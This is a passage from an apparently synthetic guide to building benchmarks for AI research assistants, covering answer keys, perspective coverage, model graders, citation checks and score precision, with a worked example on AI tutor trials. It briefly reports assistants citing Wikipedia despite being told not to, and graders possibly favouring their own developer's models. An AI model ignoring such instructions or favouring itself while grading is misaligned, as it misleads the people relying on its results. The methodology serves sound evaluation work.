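To decide which unrequested points are fair, the builder can have two specialists answer the question without seeing the key. If both include a point, it can keep a high weight. If only one does, it should become optional, and if neither does, the builder should delete it or revise the question to ask for it. The result depends on who the specialists are, and choosing the viewpoints is a separate job. Reporting scores for requested and unrequested points separately also helps readers see which kind an assistant missed.

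### Answers that change and keys that are wrong

Answers to research questions change when a new trial appears, a paper is corrected or a review is updated. Each month, SciConBench adds new Cochrane reviews and replaces outdated ones with their latest versions. Li, Du and colleagues instead state the time period in any question about a fast-moving subject, so that an answer key from 2024 still fits a question about the years up to 2024.

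Each signal in a key should include the address of its source, the date it was last checked and a saved copy of the passage. A program can fetch the sources again every month and flag any that have changed, and a person then decides whether the answer has changed too. The old key stays correct if the benchmark uses a frozen copy of the web, but on the live web it may become outdated, and an assistant that finds the corrected figure would then lose points.

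Many answer keys and questions are wrong from the start. CritPt is a set of 71 physics problems written by active researchers, but experts working for Anthropic corrected 31 of the problem statements for missing information, ambiguity or typing errors. Anthropic calls the revised set CritPT-Corrected, which helps readers distinguish its scores from those on the original. It also corrected reference answers in RiemannBench, a private set of 25 research-level maths problems.

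Grading a known good answer with the key catches some of these faults. Li, Du and colleagues did this with their source articles. ProgramBench, in which an assistant has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, allows a similar check. Anthropic dropped 34 of the benchmark's 200 tasks because the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. But this method only finds disagreements between the key and the reference answer. If an expert article is mistaken or leaves out a good finding, a key based on it will have the same fault and still pass the check.

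Assistants will therefore sometimes give valid answers that the key lacks, and the builder needs a rule for these before the test begins:

1. The grader marks any relevant, sourced claim that the key neither contains nor contradicts.
2. Two reviewers check it against the permitted sources without knowing which assistant wrote it.
3. If both accept it, the builder adds it to a new, dated version of the key.
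4. The builder grades every assistant's saved report again with that version.

Without the last step, only the assistant that prompted the correction would benefit. A disputed claim should neither earn nor lose points until the reviewers have decided.

### The key for the tutor question

The three trials had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, and stronger students gained most. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low found that Khan Academy produced similar small gains with or without an AI tutor, which students seldom used. At a US university, Liu and colleagues studied courses taught by 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final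 grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| University: access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations | +5 |
| Tennessee: gains with the tutor were small and similar to those without it | +5 |
| Contrasts the gain of 0.26 in Sierra Leone with the fall of 0.37 at the university | +4 |
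| Tennessee: students seldom used the tutor | +2 |
| University: the figure compares sections of the same course | +2 |
| Points out that one trial measured maths scores and the other final grades | +2 |
| Error: concludes that the trials show AI tutors help, or harm, learning in general | −4 |

An answer gets no points for the Sierra Leone result alone, because Claude Opus 5.5 may have trained on it. The third criterion therefore combines two findings, although a criterion should normally check only one. The builder should delete this criterion if the university paper already makes the comparison. Saying "small gains" for Tennessee doesn't meet the second criterion, since a model could guess that without reading the paper. The last three positive criteria have low weights because they cover points that the question doesn't directly request. The closed-book run may show that the criterion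 about low use is too easy to guess.

Suppose an assistant reports the university figure, contrasts it with Sierra Leone and mentions the low use in Tennessee. It says that the Tennessee gains were small but not that they were similar without the tutor. It leaves out the two remaining details and ends by concluding that AI tutors improve learning. The positive weights add up to 20, so the score is

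$$\frac{5+4+2-4}{20}=0.35$$

Without the false conclusion, the same report would have scored 0.55.

The builder should date this key to the day of the frozen copy and check the papers again before each new round of tests. The Tennessee paper is still a working paper, so its figures could change in a later version. An assistant might also find a fourth randomised trial from 2026. The question asks for the trials in general, so the reviewers should accept this one if it's genuine. But it can earn points only after the builder has dated its results and run the closed-book check on them, as with the other three.

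## Covering the relevant perspectives

A benchmark needs both varied questions and balanced answer keys, because one doesn't make up for the lack of the other. The questions should span different fields, regions and kinds of user. The key for each contested question should include the main positions, since a key can be correct on every point and still show only one side of a subject.

### Spreading the questions

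The choice of fields can raise or lower every score on a benchmark. On *DRBench Pro*, Huang and colleagues found that 16 agents averaged 54% in software development but only 29% in industrial subjects. As a simple safeguard, the builder can draw up a grid of fields, regions and kinds of user, and write one question for every cell before adding a second to any. The builder can then publish scores by field and region as well as the average.

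Some benchmark builders invent users to cover a range of perspectives. For *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose ten fields and had a language model write five personas for each, with a name, employer, role and background. The model then wrote four research tasks per persona, 200 in all. One task, written for Ethan Kim, an engineer in industrial automation, is to analyse how export controls on semiconductors affected the supply of industrial hardware. Two filters removed tasks that were too simple or that a model could answer well without search, which left 155. Seven experts with doctorates reviewed these, and 80% of the tasks received approval from at least four of the seven. The benchmark uses 100, chosen from the experts' rankings.

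Personas seem to widen the range of topics more than the range of opinions. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by models and people. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as different personas, its reviews touched on 98% of the human reviewers' topics, but every model did considerably worse at covering whole perspectives. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that even plausible personas are invented rather than sampled from real people, so a large number of them can't show how common a view is. In *DeepResearchEval*, experts judged whether the tasks needed deep research, not whether a real engineer would ask for them. Personas are useful for finding gaps in coverage, but someone from the group a persona represents should confirm that the task is realistic.

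### Listing the perspectives on one question

Wu and Bodhwani use the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?" as an illustration. A builder could list its perspectives in five steps.

1. **List positions, affected groups and aspects separately.** The positions might be to expand the streets broadly, to expand them with exemptions, or to keep current access. Affected groups include shopkeepers, delivery drivers and people with limited mobility. Aspects include air quality and access for ambulances. A list of positions alone might never mention disabled residents.
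2. **Gather candidates from several independent sources.** Research reviews supply scholarly positions, while public hearings and interviews supply the views of people affected. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark on US rulemaking, uses the comments that people submitted on proposed regulations. The builder should record where each candidate came from.
3. **Have people who disagree review the list.** Each reviewer checks that it states their own position in words they would accept, and adds what is missing. No single reviewer should have a veto, or opponents could strike out each other's positions.
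4. **Merge duplicates.** In *DOCKET*, about a dozen comments on one regulation contained some 78 ways of framing the issue, which a model merged into about 25. Without this step, a position that people express in six ways would count six times.
5. **Weight the remaining entries by evidence and relevance.** For a factual claim, the weight should follow the strength of the evidence. No study can settle a value judgement, so its weight should depend on how directly it bears on the question and how much is at stake for the people who hold it.

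### Why the tested systems shouldn't supply the list

Reports by AI assistants are an easy source of candidate questions. In *Don't Stop Early*, Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) used them to build part of a sales research benchmark, in which each report briefs a salesperson on a potential customer. The team used knowledge of the field to write 90 questions that a good briefing should answer, then added 83 that a language model derived from reports by OpenAI, Gemini and DeerFlow. Three account executives reviewed all 173, and the team kept the 104 that all three considered relevant. Questions suggested by the executives brought the list to 124.

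OpenAI, Gemini and DeerFlow also took the test. A system is very likely to cover a question derived from its own report, because it has already shown that it tends to answer that question. Suppose two systems each cover half of everything that matters, so each covers about 25 of 50 questions from experts. If the builder adds 30 questions from the first system's reports, that system will cover about 55 of the 80 (69%), and the second about 40 (50%).

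Human review doesn't remove this bias. The account executives could reject an irrelevant question, but a relevant one from Gemini's report still favours Gemini. Anything all three systems tend to miss will also be absent unless a person thinks of it.

Choubey and colleagues didn't measure the effect, but it doesn't explain why their own system had the best coverage, because that system was outside the pool. With public web search only, it scored 3.99 out of 5, against 3.53 for OpenAI and 3.51 for Gemini. However, the team that built the system also wrote the first 90 questions, which may have favoured it.

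*DRBench Pro* offers some evidence on how much the author of a list matters. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its questions and criteria, and Claude Opus 5 came first. Huang and colleagues then had Kimi K2.6 build a second version and compared four models on ten cases. Claude still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to say how much of that change was due to favouritism. As with model-written questions, any model that helps should not be one of those tested. The builder should also label the entries the model suggests so that others can recalculate the scores without them.

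### Scoring coverage and accuracy

Perspective coverage is the weighted share of the list that a report represents:

$$C=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of perspective *i*, and $c_i$ is 1 if the report covers it and 0 if not. Suppose a question has five perspectives with weights of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a report covers the first, third and fourth. Its score is (3 + 2 + 1) / 10, or 0.6. If it had covered the second instead of the fourth, it would have scored 0.8.

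This score depends on how finely the builder divides the list. If the builder splits the first position into two versions and gives each a weight of 3, the total weight rises to 13, and the same report scores 9/13, or 0.69. The builder should therefore merge duplicates before setting weights and, if a position has to be split, divide its weight among the versions.

Coverage is a form of recall, so adding positions that nobody holds doesn't lower it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair it with a form of precision called validity, the share of the positions in an answer that people support. If the report in the example presents a fourth position that no source supports, its validity is 3/4.

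Mentioning a position isn't the same as representing it. "Some disability groups object" tells the reader nothing about why they object. To count as covered, a position should pass three checks:

- The report states it in a way that its holders would accept.
- The report gives the main reason or evidence for it.
- The cited source supports what the report attributes to it.

For the first check, the best judges are the people who hold the view. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, which is built from a study of 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable.) The benchmark groups people by their opinion on each of 60 questions and scores how well an answer represents each group. The eight models tested averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1.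 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model to predict people's ratings and counts a group as covered if its average rating is above 4 on a five-point scale.

A neutral tone can't replace this check, because a bland answer may avoid giving offense by not describing anyone's view. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) points out that scores on OvertonBench fall somewhat as political neutrality rises.

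People may also approve of a flattering but false account of their position, so the citation check matters too. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited deep research products in August 2025. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% to 97.5%, depending on the product. Those products are now more than a year old, but the wide range shows why a grader can't assume that citations support the statements they accompany.

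### Breadth, depth and neutrality

Two reports can cover the same number of points in different ways. *DRBench Pro* distinguishes such reports by using a hidden tree of facts from Wikipedia for each question. The tree has ten main branches, each representing a research direction, and chains of related facts that extend up to three links from the root.

To see how the scoring works, suppose a smaller tree has three directions, each with one main point and one detail below it. Report A covers all three main points and no details. Report B covers the main point and detail of the first direction, plus the main point of the second.

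| | Points covered | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 3 of 6 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Report B | 3 of 6 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

For breadth, the main point makes up 60% of a direction's score and the detail 40%, and all directions count equally. For depth, the main point makes up 25% and the detail 75%, and the best-covered direction gets twice the weight of the next, which gets twice the weight of the third.

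The two measures rank real systems differently. Claude Opus 5 came first on both, but Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research came third in depth and eleventh in breadth. Grok 4.5 was second in breadth and fifth in depth. Huang and colleagues also had three experts rate 72 reports. The combined score agreed with the experts' ranking more closely than a simple count of criteria did (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.60).

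However, the branches in *DRBench Pro* are topics, so a report on the temperance movement could cover most of them without explaining why anyone opposed prohibition. The method therefore suits the list of aspects better than the list of positions.

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores breadth and neutrality separately. It uses 100 Wikipedia articles that were created between March and December 2025 and passed the site's "Good Article" review. Assistants write articles on the same subjects, and a model grader decides, for each of 39 criteria, whether the assistant's article or Wikipedia's is better. Eight of the criteria concern breadth and ten concern neutrality. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research and an open framework running GPT-5 both scored 59.9% on breadth, but Gemini scored 26.1% on neutrality and the GPT-5 system scored 54.2%.

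Wikipedia's new Good Articles give benchmark builders a steady supply of human-reviewed references, but assistants can easily find them. Wang, Xu and colleagues told the assistants not to read Wikipedia, yet a third of the statements in Perplexity's articles cited the Wikipedia page the article was supposed to match. The team removed these statements when checking how many of Wikipedia's facts each article contained, but the neutrality grader compared whole articles, including those statements. The 2025 articles are also too old to test today's newest models, which may have trained on them.

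### The dispute over balance

One reason to reward balance is that assistants often leave out one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked 168 debate questions and called an answer one-sided if it lacked either a statement in favour or a statement against. Even by this lenient test, the deep research products gave one-sided answers to between 54.7% and 94.8% of the questions. Some questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and the assistants tended to answer in the direction the wording suggested. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* also found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals a belief. A benchmark builder can measure the effect of leading wording by asking the same question in neutral and leading forms and comparing the views covered.

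The argument against requiring balance is that it can produce false balance, which *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines as presenting opposing views as equally credible despite a clear consensus or evidence for one side. Journalists often make this mistake while honestly trying to be fair, and benchmark builders can make it too. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, has a "Perspective Balance" criterion that calls for opposing views and no bias towards one position. This criterion suits the question about car-free streets, but a grader who applied it literally to evolution would mark down a correct report for leaving out creationism.

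Models may be less prone to false balance than people feared. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested whether a sceptical user could push three open models into it on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that the models didn't resort to it. Three models is a small sample, and answering a sceptic is a different task from writing a long report. Still, it would be unfortunate if a benchmark led developers to introduce false balance into models that didn't have it.

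Weighting positions by evidence resolves much of the dispute. On a settled factual question, a rejected position gets no positive weight, so an assistant loses no points by omitting it. If the assistant mentions the position, it has to explain that experts reject it and why, and it can lose points for presenting the two sides as equals. Wikipedia's neutrality rules similarly require articles to show how much support each view has and to describe fringe views as fringe.

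*The Table of Media Bias Elements* cites evidence that a false claim can sway readers even when a fact-check accompanies it, which is a reasonable argument for leaving such claims out altogether. But a reader who has already heard the claim may need the rebuttal. The key should require a rebuttal only if the question asks about the claim.

Someone still has to decide which questions are settled and how much weight to give each view. Wikipedia's rules weight each aspect of a topic according to its treatment in reliable published sources. This works well for physics, but in a report on car-free streets it would give too little weight to delivery drivers, who publish very little on the subject. Published evidence should therefore set the weights for factual claims, but not for what affected groups want.

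The builder can also check whether the ranking depends on the weights. In the earlier example, a second report that covers the third, fourth and fifth perspectives scores 0.4, while the first report scores 0.6. With equal weights, both score 0.6. If two assistants change places when the weights change, the builder should say so beside the ranking.

Longer reports also have an advantage on coverage because they have room for more perspectives. Graders' preference for longer answers is a separate problem. When Huang and colleagues gave seven models the same search tools, Gemma 4 31B wrote an average of 630 words and scored 32%, while Qwen3.8 Max averaged 2,302 words and scored 48%. But length alone doesn't guarantee coverage. Among systems using their own search tools, Grok 4.5 averaged 1,732 words and scored about five points more than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, which averaged 8,987.

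The same team then repeated 24 of the cases with a target of 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max fell from 49.1% to 43.3%, and GLM 5.2 took first place with 44.3%, although it exceeded the target by about 300 words. Qwen3.8 Max still beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 5.2 points at almost the same length, so a large part of the gap between them was not due to length.

Huang and colleagues set no length limit in their main test because a limit also measures how well a model condenses. For a contested question, that is a good reason to set one, since deciding how much space each position deserves is part of the work. The grader should ignore everything beyond the limit.

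### The perspectives on the tutor question

The three tutor trials had mixed results, so no reading of them is fringe yet. The reviewers might include a researcher who develops AI tutors, a teacher who has given up on them and somebody who knows the schools in Sierra Leone. Their list could look like this:

| Perspective | Kind | Weight | To earn it, the report must |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutors can raise attainment | Position | 3 | Compare the gain in Sierra Leone with a later trial's result |
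| Access to an AI tutor can lower attainment | Position | 3 | Give the fall in final grades at the university |
| An AI tutor may add little to ordinary learning software | Position | 3 | Say that the Tennessee gains were similar without the tutor |
| Students may not use the tutor | Aspect | 2 | Report the low use in Tennessee |
| Test scores and grades may measure different things | Aspect | 1 | Name the measures in Sierra Leone and at the university |
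| Teachers may affect how well a tutor works | Affected group | 1 | Compare teacher-led use in Sierra Leone with a later trial |
| Weaker students may gain less | Affected group | 0 for now | Say who gained most in Sierra Leone |

The last perspective matters to any school, but it is based only on the Sierra Leone result. The builder could therefore give it a weight of 2 only in a test without Claude Opus 5.5.

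The sample report that scored 0.35 on the rubric covers the first, second and fourth perspectives, which are worth 8 of the 13 available points, so its coverage score is 0.62. Its rubric score is lower partly because the rubric penalises its false conclusion and the coverage score doesn't. The builder should publish the two scores side by side, because adding them would reward some sentences twice.

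## Grading the answers

Once the answer key is ready, the builder can use a program that applies a fixed rule, human experts or a model to grade the answers.

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Almost nothing once written | Same result every time | Rejects a right answer in an unexpected form, or accepts a right number in a wrong sentence |
| Human expert | Hours of skilled work | Varies, especially on matters of judgement | Misreads a passage or applies a personal standard |
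| Model grader | $0.50 to $1 per report in *DEER* | Varies with the model, its instructions and the order of the answers | Overlooks errors in a long report, or accepts plausible text |

A matching rule is the best way to mark a single number or a list of names. It is unreliable for prose, because a rule that looks for 0.37 would accept both "raised grades by 0.37" and "lowered grades by 0.37". Experts can tell the two apart, but few benchmark builders can afford to have them mark thousands of criteria for every new model. Builders usually have a model mark the answers instead, and have people check a sample of its marks.

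### How a model grader checks one criterion

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *LiveResearchBench*, put over 1,500 hours of human work into 100 research tasks, tested 17 systems on them, and graded the reports with a suite of methods called DeepEval. One task asks how large the US market for enterprise AI services is. An item on its checklist asks whether the report gives the market size for 2024 and 2025. A model can grade an item like this in five steps:

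1. A program gives the grader the question, the item and the report, but not the name of the system that wrote it.
2. The grader finds every passage about the size of the market and quotes it.
3. The grader compares the quotations with each part of the item, looking for one figure for 2024 and another for 2025.
4. The grader returns 1 if the report meets the whole item and 0 if anything is missing, and gives a reason.
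5. The program confirms that the quotations really appear in the report, and repeats the check if they don't.

DeepEval's instructions give no credit for partial answers. If an item requires a name, a date and a working link, a report with only two of them gets 0. A report also gets 0 if it explains how to find a requested figure but doesn't give it.

However, the checklist doesn't contain the correct market size, because the tasks ask for current information, which changes. The grader can see that a report gives a figure but has nothing to compare it with, so an invented figure could pass. An answer key with dated facts, like the one for the tutor question, avoids this problem.

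### Different methods for different qualities

DeepEval uses three grading methods for the five qualities below, and a separate procedure to check whether sources support the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both grade every report, and the final score is the average of their scores.

| Quality | Method | Published agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The same ten yes-or-no questions for every report | 98.3% |
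| Coverage | A yes-or-no checklist for each task | 100% |
| Consistency | The graders list contradictions, and each one found can lower the score | 82% |
| Presence of citations | The graders list factual claims that lack a proper source | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | The graders compare the report with a baseline report, in both orders | 92.5% |

The percentages aren't comparable, and some are less impressive than they look. For presentation and coverage, an expert marked each item alone, then read the models' verdicts and chose the best. The 100% figure means the expert always agreed with Gemini, GPT-5 or both. But when two graders disagree on a yes-or-no item, the expert has to agree with one of them, so even mediocre graders would do well on this measure. The separate figures for presentation are more useful. The expert agreed with Gemini in 95% of cases and with GPT-5 in 85%.

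People checked 128 of the consistency problems the graders had reported, and 128 of the problems with the presence of citations. The resulting figures show how often a reported problem was real, but not how many problems the graders missed. The figure for depth comes from just 40 comparisons, all of which the candidate graders had disagreed on.

Wang, Ming and colleagues also tried the simplest method, a single rating from 0 to 10, and found that it matched human judgement less than 60% of the time. The graders tended to form a good overall impression of a report and then stop looking for faults. Requiring them to list each error prevents this, but it favours short reports, which have fewer opportunities for error. A builder who counts errors should also publish the number of errors per thousand words.

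GPT-5 drafted the checklists, which experts then reviewed, and was one of the two graders, but it also took the test. GPT-5 and two multi-agent systems that ran on it had the three highest average scores. They may have been the best systems in 2025, but these results alone don't rule out bias in their favour.

### Checking a citation

DeepEval checks citations with an agent that can open web pages. The agent first groups all the claims that cite the same link, so that it has to open each page only once. Then it works through three questions:

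1. Does the link work? If the page doesn't load, the citation is invalid.
2. Is the page relevant? The agent reads the title and opening lines, and stops if a report on healthcare has linked to, say, an article about phones.
3. Does the page support the claim? The agent reads the content and decides this for each claim in the group.

Wang, Ming and colleagues ran this check on three of the best systems. In reports on market analysis, GPT-5 averaged 65 citation errors, Grok-4 Deep Research 74 and Open Deep Research 92. At least two thirds of each system's errors were claims that the cited page didn't support, which a check for dead links would have missed.

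These totals partly reflect a harsh counting rule. If a claim cites five sources and only one supports it, the other four each count as an error. The rule discourages padding, but it also makes a well-supported claim with a few loosely related sources look worse than a claim with one bad source. Counting unsupported claims and superfluous sources separately would be fairer.

If the assistants worked from a frozen copy of the web, the grader has to check their citations against that copy. Otherwise, an accurate citation could look false because the page changed after the test.

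Many claims in a report have no link beside them. A report may cite a survey once and return to its findings two sections later, for example. *DEER* handles this by tracing each sentence back to earlier sentences that it depends on. The sources to check for a sentence $s$ are then

$$V(s)=C(s)\cup\bigcup_{r\in R(s)}C(r)$$

where $C(s)$ is the set of sources cited in the sentence itself and $R(s)$ is the set of earlier sentences it relies on. In tests, GPT-5-mini found about 92% of the claims in a report. It was less reliable at sorting them into types, such as claims with a link, claims whose source is elsewhere in the report and claims that nobody could check (F1 of 69%). Some claims that need checking will therefore escape.

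Checking claims in groups of 20 instead of one by one cut the cost per 1,000 claims from $12.84 to $3.46 and raised the F1 from 87% to 92%.

A supported claim can still be false if its source is wrong. For example, a developer's announcement may support a flattering claim about its own tutor. The citation score therefore can't replace the comparison with the answer key.

### Giving the grader an expert's notes

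A grader may apply a criterion carefully and still miss an error that a specialist would notice. *DEER* therefore gives its graders notes for each of its 50 report tasks. The tasks began as questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which specialists rewrote as requests for reports. For the notes, one specialist listed what a good report must contain, and another from the same field reviewed the list. The graders use these notes together with 101 rubric items that are the same for every task, and score each item from 1 to 10.

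To see what each part contributed, *DEER* collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports. Five models then graded the same reports with increasing amounts of help.

| What the graders had | Correlation with experts | Pairwise agreement with experts | Agreement among the five models (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgement | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| Broad dimensions as well | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
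| The 101 rubric items as well | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| The expert's notes as well | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance. It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance.

The 101 items alone did no better than the broad dimensions, so a longer rubric isn't necessarily better. The largest gain after the broad dimensions came from the notes, which described the correct content for the graders. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 and a pairwise agreement of 79%, so the best version of the method is roughly comparable to a second expert. With an alpha of 0.55, however, the choice of grader could still affect a system's score substantially.

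### Testing the graders with planted errors

Agreement with experts doesn't show which errors a grader overlooks. To find out, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the work of research agents in *Time to REFLECT*. A language model changed only one step or passage to introduce a single failure, such as missing evidence. Two people then confirmed that the failure was present in the changed version and absent from the original.

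The result was 140 pairs with a failure in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report. Fourteen models scored the two versions of each pair separately. A model succeeded only if it scored the original higher.

The best success rates were 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. A tie counted as a failure, so a grader that gave everything the same score would get 0%, not the 50% expected from coin tosses. Several models came close to 0%. Treating ties as failures makes sense for a benchmark, because a tie means the report lost no points for its error.

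The graders did much better when they read one passage at a time. On report failures, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. Scoring qualities such as relevance and factual accuracy separately also helped. Without separate scores, Gemini reached only 23.2%, even reading passage by passage. Reading the whole report worked better for broad faults, such as drifting off topic. A benchmark builder can have the grader check facts passage by passage, then read the full report once for relevance and structure.

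The experiment dates from May 2026, and newer models may be better graders. The planted failures were also deliberately small, while a bad report usually has several larger ones. The results are therefore a poor predictor of how well any particular grader would do today, but the method is easy to reuse.

### Facts and judgement

Answers are harder to grade when there is no list of facts to compare them with. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher out of five.

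The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. They got this figure by drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Most of the other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang's rerun from November 2026, found that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. With 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise, but they give no sign that models that are better at research in general are also better at judging it.

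Two biases explain some of the failures. Swapping the order of the proposals changed the probability that a model assigned to its choice by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

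People find this kind of judgement difficult as well. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before any discussion, and discussion alone didn't help, with agreement at 49% across all ratings afterwards. But agreement reached 68% for ratings in which the researcher was strongly confident, and was higher still when the two scores were further apart. The work also took about 90 hours of researchers' time for the 45 prompts, because four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five. That is nearly an hour for each pair in the finished benchmark.

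Some benchmarks avoid the need for a judge by measuring outcomes. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has a model design experiments on a fixed problem while a separate agent writes the code, and measures how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares proposals that models write from the literature up to 2025 with the work that researchers published in 2026. Under this method, a good idea that nobody pursued gets no credit, and a model that trained on the 2026 papers would have an advantage.

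Choosing between safety proposals is a different task from grading a report on tutoring, so the 60% figure doesn't directly apply. But both tasks are probably difficult for the same reason. A criterion such as "interprets the evidence well" requires the grader to have expertise in the subject. Checking for a listed fact only requires deciding whether two statements mean the same thing, because experts have already put their knowledge into the key.

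In a model-graded benchmark, most of the score should depend on whether a report states the facts listed in the rubric. The builder can often turn a matter of judgement into a listed fact, for example by replacing "interprets the trials sensibly" with "points out that the trials measured different outcomes". Human experts should grade a sample of reports on whatever still requires judgement, such as the quality of the whole argument, and the builder should report their scores separately.

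### How to validate a grader

The builder should first draw a random sample of criteria and reports, and have two people mark each one independently. They shouldn't see the model's verdict beforehand, because a fluent explanation could persuade them. After they settle their disagreements, the builder compares their verdicts with the grader's. With 200 verdicts, the result might be:

| | Grader: met | Grader: not met |
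|---|---|---|
| **People: met** | 140 | 10 |
| **People: not met** | 20 | 30 |

The grader agrees with the people on 170 of the 200 verdicts, or 85%. But both of them say "met" most of the time, so they would often agree by chance. People say it in 75% of cases and the grader in 80%, which gives an expected agreement of

$$p_e=0.75\times 0.80+0.25\times 0.20=0.65$$

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the actual agreement fills:

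$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.65}{1-0.65}\approx 0.57$$

A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the people 75% of the time and have a kappa of 0. The most useful comparison for the grader's kappa is the kappa between the two people before they settled their disagreements, because a grader can't be expected to do much better than that. The grader in the table is also lenient. It passed 20 of the 50 criteria that people had marked as not met, so a plausible but wrong report would score too high.

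The builder next tests the grader with planted errors, taking reports that people have already graded and changing one thing in each, such as a number, the direction of an effect or the source of a claim. The grader should lower the score every time. The builder should also make changes that don't affect quality, such as rewording a passage or repeating a paragraph to make the report longer. If these raise the score, the grader is rewarding style or length.

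The grader should come from a different developer than any tested system. When that's impossible, the builder can use two graders from different developers and publish both sets of scores, so readers can see whether either grader favours its own developer's model. If the builder changes the grader or its instructions, they need to validate it again. Using a model with downloadable weights helps, because its developer can't withdraw it halfway through a comparison.

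### Grading one answer to the tutor question

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are taking the test, so the grader shouldn't come from OpenAI or Anthropic. GLM 5.3, which was already the safer choice for the closed-book screening, can do the job if it passes the validation. Suppose it receives this invented answer:

In Sierra Leone, eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. At a US university, however, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. In Tennessee, students made small gains that were about the same with Khan Academy's AI tutor as without it. The effect of a tutor seems to depend on how a school uses it.

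| Criterion | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|
| University: final grades fell by 0.37 | Met, with the right direction and size | 5 |
| Tennessee: gains small and similar without the tutor | Met | 5 |
| Contrasts the gain of 0.26 with the fall of 0.37 | Met | 4 |
| Tennessee: students seldom used the tutor | Not mentioned | 0 |
| University: compares sections of the same course | Not mentioned | 0 |
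| Points out the different outcome measures | Borderline | 0 |
| Error: concludes that tutors help, or harm, in general | Not present | 0 |

The answer scores 14 out of 20, or 0.70. Its last sentence gets no points because a model could write it without reading any of the trials.

The borderline criterion is worth 2 points. The answer mentions maths scores and final grades but doesn't point out the difference, and two careful people could disagree about whether that is enough. The builder decides that it isn't, adds the ruling to the key and applies it to every report. The opposite ruling would have given a score of 0.80.

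Changing "lowered" to "raised" is a good planted error. The answer should then fail the first and third criteria, and its score should drop from 0.70 to 0.25. If the score doesn't change, the grader is matching numbers without reading the sentence around them.

The builder should check the citations separately. Suppose the link for the university figure leads to *One Click Away*, the paper on the Tennessee trial. The link works and the page is about a randomised trial of an AI tutor, so the citation passes the first two checks. It fails the third because the paper reports a different trial and came out two months before the university results. The builder should check the logs to see whether the assistant ever opened the university paper. If it did, it probably mixed up two links. If it didn't, the correct figure must have come from somewhere else, and the builder has to find out where before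 counting those points.

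## Deciding how much a score proves

Averaging the grades gives each system a score, and how much that score proves depends on its precision and its validity. Precision is how little the score would change if the builder repeated the test with other questions of the same kind. Validity is whether the score measures research ability. A quiz of 10,000 trivia questions would produce very precise scores, but they would be almost useless for judging research ability.

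### The precision of 25 tasks

On BioStudyBench, GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% of its runs and GLM 5.3 passed 81.3%, a gap of 13.4 points. To find out whether chance could explain the gap, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The standard error of the difference is then

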